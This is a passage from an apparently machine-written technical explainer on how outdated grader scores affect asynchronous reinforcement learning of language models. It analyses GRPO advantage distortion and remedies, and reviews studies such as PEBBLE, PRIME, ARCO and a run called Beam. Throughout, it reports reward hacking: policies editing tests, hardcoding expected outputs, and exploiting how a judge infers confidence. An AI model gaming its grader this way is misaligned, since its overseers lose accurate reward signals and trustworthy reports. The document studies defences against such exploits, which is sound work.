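| Minute 8 | Old | 1 | +1 | 0 |
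| Minute 20 | Fixed | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Minute 30 | Fixed | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a single rubric, all four rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on the weights.

The learner now makes the first two rollouts more likely and the last two less likely. All four rollouts use the exploit, so the effects on the exploit roughly cancel. The updates instead reinforce whatever else distinguishes the early rollouts from the late ones. The most systematic difference is that the early ones are shorter, so the policy learns to write shorter versions of the exploit and does not learn to stop using it.

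The size of this false signal doesn't depend on the size of the fix. If the new rubric had lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.79, the standard deviation would have been 0.005 and the advantages would still have been +1, +1, −1 and −1. In a group whose rewards would otherwise be equal, slightly rewording a judge's instructions can therefore distort the advantages as much as a major correction.

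Agent training is especially prone to mixing grader versions within a group, because a group's rollouts can finish hours apart. Uneven progress within groups was the largest source of lag in Reflection AI's Beam run. It would also spread a group across grader versions if the system scored each rollout on completion. The method in *FlashREINFORCE* avoids mixed groups by generating only one rollout per prompt, though its scores can still be outdated.

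If the old grader scored every answer in a group, the group doesn't have this problem. GRPO also removes any difference between the grader versions that only shifts or rescales all the group's scores. The old scores therefore distort the training signal only if the two versions rank the answers differently or produce different relative gaps between scores.

### The effects outlast the old scores

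A limit on lag determines how long scores from the old rubric can stay in the training data. If the learner never uses a score more than four updates old, every score in the batch will come from the new rubric within a few updates of a rubric fix. But the old scores can still affect training in three ways.

The old grader may have shaped the policy's weights over hundreds of updates, and the new grader may have trouble reversing the effects of those updates. Suppose the old grader rewarded an exploit, and the policy now uses it in 99% of rollouts. In a group of eight, every rollout will use the exploit with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The fixed grader then gives them all a 0, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. The exploit could therefore persist long after the last of the old grader's scores is gone.

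**The value function.** In methods such as PPO, the learner also trains a value function, or critic, on the recorded scores. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) proves that a critic trained in the ordinary way on stale rollouts converges to the value of the old policy. This happens because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the training targets. By the same argument, a critic trained on old scores will predict the scores the old grader would have given.

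Suppose a prompt's average score was 0.7 under the old grader and is 0.5 under the new one. A new score of 0.6 is above the new average, but at first it gets an advantage of −0.1 because the baseline is still 0.7. If each update closes 5% of the gap between the baseline and the new average, about 60% of the gap remains after ten updates.

How much an outdated critic harms training depends on how the learner computes advantages. If the learner subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward, an outdated prediction mainly adds noise, because it shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally. But many PPO implementations also use the critic's predictions in place of later rewards, so the old grader's standards directly affect the update. The critic correction proposed by Zhao and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because the critic's training target still contains the recorded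 reward.

AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients. With a typical decay factor of 0.9 per update, gradients from before the grader fix still have 35% of the weight after 10 updates and 12% after 20. AdamW also averages the squared gradients, often with a factor of 0.999, so those from before the fix still have 90% of the weight after 100 updates. This average affects the size of the steps more than their direction.

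### Four remedies and what they cost

Developers can rescore old rollouts, score each group with a single grader version, discard old scores, or empty the pipeline before changing the grader. The comparison below follows from the equations above, not from an experiment that tested all four options.

| Remedy | Old scores after the change | Groups with mixed versions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
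| Rescore at use | None | None, if the system rescores whole groups | More grading, or a longer wait for it |
| One version per group | Some remain | None | Later scoring, or an old grader that has to keep running |
| Discard old scores | None | None, if the system discards whole groups | Lost rollouts, possibly more of them from hard problems |
| Drain the pipeline | None | None | Idle actors while the last rollouts finish |

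#### Rescoring

Rescoring sets $j = m$ when the learner uses the rollout, so the reward-difference term disappears. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning from human preferences, rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

Rescoring adds little work if the grader changes only occasionally. For example, if the queue holds two batches of finished rollouts and the grader changes once every 100 updates, rescoring adds about 2% to the grading work. If the grader changes at every update, it takes less work to grade each rollout only once, just before training. But then the learner may have to wait for the grader, because the system can no longer overlap most of the grading with generation.

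Grading can take considerable time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that model-based grading made each training step 43.5% longer than rule-based grading, even when grading overlapped with generation. Some systems have spare grading capacity, however. In a test for *RollPacker* (2025), a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge was only about 22.6% utilized on average.

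Rescoring also requires the system to save everything the grader examines. Beam's judge reviewed only the final code patch, which is easy to store. If a grader inspects the files and running programs an agent leaves behind, the system has to keep a copy of that whole environment.

If full rescoring is too expensive, developers could rescore a random sample. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, study how to estimate a policy's value when the reward changes at known times. Using the old data adds bias, but dropping it leaves a small, noisy sample. Their approach builds on the difference estimator, a method from survey statistics, which uses old data as a first guess and corrects it with new data. With $N$ old scores and a random sample $S$ of $n$ rescored rollouts, a simple version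 is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{\text{old}}(y_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\big(r_{\text{new}}(y_i) - r_{\text{old}}(y_i)\big)$$

If 1,000 rollouts average 0.70 under the old grader, and rescoring a random 100 of them lowers their scores by 0.15 on average, the estimated average under the new grader is 0.55. This estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the old scores are, but it gets noisier the more the corrections vary. If only 5% of the rollouts use an exploit, the sample will contain about five of them, each representing ten in the full set.

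The same formula gives an unbiased policy gradient if each score multiplies its rollout's weighted gradient term. This step is a derivation that Liu and colleagues did not test. They tested value estimates, mostly on recommendation problems rather than language-model training. The formula also doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which divides by a group's standard deviation, so its gradient isn't a simple average.

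#### One grader version per group

A pipeline could assign a grader version to each group at the start, much as *DORA* assigns a policy version to each rollout. This prevents false reward differences within a group, but groups that started before the change still train the policy on the old reward. It also requires the old grader to keep running. A group with a six-hour rollout would be scored by a grader that is at least six hours old.

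Scoring the whole group when its last rollout finishes is usually better than scoring each rollout as it finishes. GRPO can't use the group before then, so the only added delay is the grading. To avoid that delay, the system can score each rollout immediately, record the grader version, and rescore the early ones only if the version has changed by the time the group is complete. A second check just before training would also catch changes made while the group was in the queue.

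#### Discarding old scores

Discarding rollouts is simple, but it wastes the compute used to generate them. If the system drops only those with old scores, each group in progress loses the rollouts that finished first, leaving only the slower ones to compare.

Dropping the whole group avoids that but removes some prompts more often than others. A group whose rollouts finish over an hour is six times as likely to span a given rubric fix as one whose rollouts finish over ten minutes. If the groups that finish over longer periods are mostly attempts at hard problems, frequent grader changes could remove a noticeable share of those problems from the training data.

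#### Draining the pipeline

To drain the pipeline, the actors stop starting new rollouts, the old grader scores the rollouts still in flight, and the learner trains on all of them before the developers switch graders. All the rewards in a batch then come from the same grader.

In some designs, the grader can change between batches without extra waiting. The pipeline that Lu and Luo describe is empty at the end of every iteration, so developers can change the grader then. ARCO also scores a whole batch with one version of its grader before updating it. In a continuous pipeline, the actors would gradually fall idle while the slowest rollouts finish, which could take more than six hours with rollouts like Beam's.

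In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised a rubric throughout training and found that waiting for each revision before scoring nearly doubled training time.

Draining is also a poor choice if the old grader is known to be wrong, because the learner keeps training on that grader's scores until the pipeline is empty. After an exploit appears, it is better to fix the grader at once and rescore the waiting rollouts. Developers could also use the rescored rollouts to retrain the critic before policy updates resume, and reset the optimizer's running averages at the same time. The exploit would still be in the policy's weights, and if nearly every rollout uses it, GRPO will need examples of honest solutions before the new grader can have much effect.

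## What has been observed in pipelines that changed their grader during training?

Researchers have changed graders during training since at least 2017, but they have seldom measured how outdated scores affect the policy. In one of the two experiments that come closest, a simulated robot learned to walk much better when the system rescored old experience with its newest reward model. In the other, a language model learned about equally well from scores one version old and from current ones. Reflection AI also rewrote rubrics during Beam's asynchronous run, but it doesn't say what happened to rollouts already scored with the old rubrics.

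### A reward model that trains alongside the agent

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the true score. Three processes ran asynchronously:

- The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to maximize the reward that a reward model predicted.
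- People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one.
- The reward model trained on these comparisons and sent its new weights back to the first process.

The reward could therefore change at any time. The team chose policy-gradient methods because they handle a changing reward relatively well. On Atari they used A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, which discards its data after each update, so scores from an old reward model don't last long. This is almost the reverse of a typical asynchronous language-model pipeline, where the grader stays fixed and the policy data gets old.

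The team took several other precautions. They rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant mean and spread, so a new reward model that merely scored everything higher didn't change the training signal. On the robot tasks, they rewarded varied actions, because the algorithm used there can explore too little when its reward keeps changing. Before an Atari agent began learning, they trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of random play, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn bad habits from an untrained grader. They also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so it gave enough weight to the agent's recent behavior.

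With 700 human comparisons, the robots learned nearly as well as they did with the true reward. Training on learned rewards was less stable, but the team didn't test how much of the instability came from changes in the reward model and how much from its errors.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested what happens when the comparisons used to train the reward model all come from the beginning of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

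This result is a good reason to keep updating a grader, but it isn't evidence that outdated scores are harmful. The agent had begun to behave in ways the reward model hadn't learned to judge, and rescoring its play with the same reward model would have produced the same scores.

### PEBBLE: rescoring the whole buffer

Discarding data after one update is wasteful when the data is slow to collect. PEBBLE, which rescores all stored experience, therefore uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains repeatedly on a large replay buffer. In the locomotion tests, the system collected new comparisons every 20,000 steps (roughly 20 episodes), retrained the reward model, and then replaced every score in the buffer. In most experiments, these comparisons came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward, so the team could measure progress exactly.

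*PEBBLE* tests rescoring on a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per setting. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and letting the robot explore without a task before training improved it further. The paper shows these results only as learning curves and gives no number for either gain.

The scores in the runs without rescoring were probably very old. At 70 comparisons per session, the budget of 1,400 allowed 20 versions of the reward model. If the buffer kept everything and the learner sampled from it evenly, the average score was about 9.5 versions old by the end of the last session. The oldest scores were probably also poor, since the first reward model was trained on only 70 comparisons.

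This ablation is the most direct evidence that outdated scores can do harm. With or without rescoring, the learner trained on old behavior from a replay buffer, and the intended difference was whether the scores were current. The two groups of robots would also have collected different experience as they learned, but that difference is a result of the scores.

The effect is probably not the same size in a language-model pipeline where scores are only a version or two old. Outdated scores also distort soft actor-critic's value function, a problem that GRPO avoids. Rescoring also took little compute in PEBBLE because its reward model was a set of three small networks rather than a large model judge.

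### Changing the reward model between runs

Developers can avoid mixing scores from different graders by changing the grader only between runs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Researchers collected comparisons of answers from their best current models, added them to the older comparisons, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those to train new policies. The reward model stayed the same within each run, so no rollouts were in flight when it changed.

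Reflection AI used a similar loop for part of Beam. The final model combines an agent model with a separately trained alignment model for conversation, safety and following instructions. Every two weeks, people rated answers from the latest checkpoints on 200–300 prompts. The developers used these ratings to recalibrate both the reward model for open-ended conversation and a separate judge for evaluations.

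The ratings show why a fixed grader can become inaccurate during training. For early, weak checkpoints, people's overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A reward model calibrated on the early answers would have kept rewarding coverage even after it mattered less to people.

Reflection AI went through three versions of this training recipe. In the first, the model's score on an internal comparison test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second used stronger judges and reference answers, but progress stopped early. The third included fixes for further exploits, and scores rose throughout training. Each version changed several things at once, so the gains can't be attributed to a fresher grader alone.

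The alignment model also learned to exploit a reward for factual questions. The reward originally had five levels, from confidently correct to incorrect, and the model took advantage of the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. The developers replaced the scale with three levels (1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer) and tightened the judge's instructions. The old and new graders could therefore differ on the content of an answer that the old scale counted as hedged but correct, as well as on its score.

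### Beam's rubric updates during an asynchronous run

Reflection AI changed the grader while training the agent model. On programming and terminal tasks, an automated test checked each solution, and a judge model then compared those that passed with a rubric of known reward hacks, such as editing the tests or hardcoding the expected outputs. A flagged solution lost its correctness reward but kept its length penalty, so it earned the same as a failed attempt of equal length. The developers updated the rubrics as the policy discovered new hacks.

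The judge model's weights stayed fixed, while its written criteria had version numbers. Under the strictest setting, a rollout failed if the judge didn't respond after several retries, so a pass could not earn a reward without a review. The developers also monitored the model's reasoning for signs of intent to cheat, but they didn't train on what they found.

Reflection AI does not say how many times it updated the rubrics or how it treated rollouts in flight. It also does not say whether it rescored rollouts waiting for the learner, or whether every rollout in a group was scored with the same rubric version. The version numbers would have made it possible to find outdated scores, but the system may not have checked for them.

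The training ran as twelve jobs, and some failures forced a job to restart from a saved checkpoint, which could discard recent rollouts. If the developers changed rubrics between jobs, fewer old scores may have carried over. If they changed rubrics while a job was running, groups could have contained scores from both the old and new versions.

Two features of the design would have limited the damage. The judge reviewed only solutions that had passed the tests, so a rubric update couldn't change the reward for those that failed. Also, a score can't be older than the time since its rollout finished, and part of Beam's policy lag built up before then, during generation.

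The developers also repeatedly removed tasks during development when they found new exploits. Removing a task stops future rollouts on it, but rollouts that have already earned a reward still need to be discarded or rescored.

Beam's gradients were stable and its benchmark scores rose, so the rubric changes did not make the run fail. But Reflection AI doesn't report the rate of reward hacking before and after an update, so it's unknown how quickly the new rubrics worked or whether scores from the old rubrics delayed their effect.

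*Reward Engine* (2026) instead freezes the grader while it is in use. The system first tests the reward against counterexamples and accepts a repair only if the repaired version also handles the cases collected earlier. Freezing the grader avoids mixing scores from different versions, but it also prevents the grader from responding to exploits that first appear during training.

### How quickly a policy responds to a new grader

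Reflection AI's work on the alignment model provides a way to estimate how fast a policy abandons a behavior that its grader penalizes. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with the behavior and $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Let $g$ be the reward advantage of the behavior over the alternatives, in within-group standard deviations. Under GRPO, the log-odds then change at a rate of about

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

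where $t$ counts batches and $k$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behavior spreads if $g$ is positive and declines if $g$ is negative.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes very common behaviors hard to remove. It is 0.25 when half the rollouts use an exploit and 0.0099 when 99% do, so for the same $g$, the log-odds fall about 25 times more slowly in the second case. This fits the earlier argument that GRPO learns little from a new grader once nearly every rollout in a group uses the same exploit.

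The developers estimated $k$ from a single run and used it to predict the reward gains in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the starting model's best reward in several attempts. With the same $k$, they could also predict whether a particular misbehavior would spread or decline under different reward functions.

$g$ was measured at the start of training, so the result doesn't show what happens when the grader changes partway through. It does suggest that developers could prepare for a change by scoring a few dozen recent groups with both the old and new graders and checking whether $g$ changes sign for the behavior they want to remove.

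### ARCO: a rubric model that learns from the same batch

ARCO updates its grader far more often than Beam did, but in a synchronous loop. For each action of its document-searching agent, a rubric model writes three criteria and scores the action against them. In each iteration, the current policy generates a batch of rollouts, and the current rubric model scores all of them. The learner then updates both models on that batch, so the policy never trains on a score from an earlier version of the rubric model.

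The rubric model learns from the final answer, which earns a reward $R$ of 1 if it's correct and 0 otherwise. If $s_t$ is the score for step $t$, the main part of the training loss is

$$\left(\sum_t s_t - R\right)^2$$

Suppose the agent makes two searches and then answers correctly, and the rubric model scores the three steps 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. These total 0.7, so the update raises the scores toward a total of 1. This trains the grader on the policy's latest behavior without anyone labeling individual steps. A second term keeps the wording of the criteria close to the initial rubric model's, because the model being trained might otherwise write meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores.

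For the first few epochs, ARCO trains the policy only on the final reward while the rubric model catches up with the policy's rollouts. Tian and colleagues didn't test this delay separately. They also didn't compare ARCO with a version that froze the rubric model after its initial training, so their results don't show how much the continual updates contributed.

ARCO's closest test of whether changing the grader helps replaced the generated criteria with three fixed ones. This lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 42.8% to 38.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two documents. But the full method also writes different criteria for each action, which could explain the gain without any change to the grader during training. ARCO also beat AgentPRM, which uses a frozen step-by-step reward model, by 1.6 to 10 points across six settings, but the two methods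 differ in other ways too.

Making the rubric model larger didn't help. Accuracy was 42.8% with rubric models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and 42.0% with one of 8 billion. Tian and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may be easier to keep synchronized with the policy. But the 0.8-point gap is only 4 of the 500 test questions, so it's weak evidence for that. They also propose asynchronous rubric updates to reduce ARCO's overhead, which would introduce the grader staleness that the current design avoids.

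### PRIME: scores one version old

PRIME, a method from 2025, also updates its grader during training, but it rewards individual tokens. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added newer methods, explains, PRIME learns these rewards from the correctness of final answers alone. The grader is a language model with weights $\phi$, and the reward for a token is

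$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the token rewards in a rollout add up to a good prediction of whether its answer is correct. The advantage combines them with the reward for the final answer.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), which introduced PRIME, includes a small test of grader staleness. In the default setup, the grader scores a batch before updating on it, so the policy trains on scores that are one version old. In the alternative, the grader updates first and then scores the same batch again. The comparison changes the age of the scores but not the age of the rollouts.

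The updated grader judged the rollouts more accurately, as expected, since it had just trained on their outcomes. But the policy learned about equally well in both setups, and the researchers recommended the default because it takes less compute.

This result is encouraging for graders that change gradually, but the test was mild. The lag was a single version, and one update changes a neural network only slightly. The reward for the final answer came from fixed rules, so it was never stale. The same grader version scored every rollout in a group. PRIME also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it wouldn't magnify a tiny difference between versions as GRPO can. The result doesn't show that a pipeline can keep using old scores after developers fix a serious error in a rubric.

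### Kimi K2 and DR Tulu

Moonshot AI's 2025 language model, Kimi K2, acts as its own critic on tasks without a verifiable answer. It compares its own outputs against a set of rubrics, and its preferences become rewards. During training, Moonshot AI keeps updating the critic on fresh rollouts from tasks that do have verifiable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to subjective tasks. Generation and training alternate on the same machines. The Kimi K2 report describes this design but does not include measurements of how often the critic needs updating or how its old scores affect training.

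*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an agent that searches the web and writes answers with citations. Tian and colleagues describe its method as a buffer of rubrics that changes with the policy's rollouts, while the judge that applies them stays frozen. Beam's grader also changed in its text but not its weights. A change in text alone can still reverse the reward for a rollout.

Tian and colleagues compared this evolving-rubric method with one that writes a fixed rubric for each question in advance. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on three sets of questions.

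| Questions | Policy | Fixed rubrics | Evolving rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 32.2% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 29.6% | 28.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-4B | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| MuSiQue | Llama-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 14.6% |

The fixed rubrics did better in every comparison, although some of the gaps are tiny. These questions have short answers, so a rubric can help less with them than with the long research reports that DR Tulu's method was built for. Still, a grader that changes during training isn't necessarily better than a fixed one, and a team that adds rubric updates to an asynchronous pipeline should check that the updates help before spending compute on rescoring old rollouts.

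*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two other designs. EvoRubrics trains the policy and a rubric generator jointly. Rubric ARM alternates between training a rubric generator and training the judge that uses its rubrics.

### How directly did these studies test grader staleness?

| Case | Grader changes | Treatment of old scores | Policy data | Test of old against current scores |
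|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Continual | Dropped with the data | Fresh | None |
| *PEBBLE* | Every 20,000 steps in locomotion tests | Replaced at every change | Replay buffer | Rescoring helped on one robot task |
| Anthropic, 2022 | About weekly, between runs | Not carried into the next run | New run for each grader | None |
| Beam's agent model | During the run, number not given | Not stated | Asynchronous | None |
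| ARCO | After every batch | Used once, while current | Fresh | None |
| PRIME | Every batch | Used once, one version old | Fresh | Little difference from current scores |

PEBBLE and PRIME varied the age of the scores without deliberately changing the age of the policy data. Each compared only two conditions, and neither used an asynchronous language-model pipeline. None of these studies trained a language model at several levels of grader staleness while holding policy staleness constant. None corrected a faulty grader while rollouts were in flight and compared rescoring with keeping the old scores.

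Feedback other than rewards can also become outdated. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent, and the critic uses an official score to write one or two suggestions for improvement. If the critic falls behind the agent, its advice becomes outdated, though the official score can still be correct.
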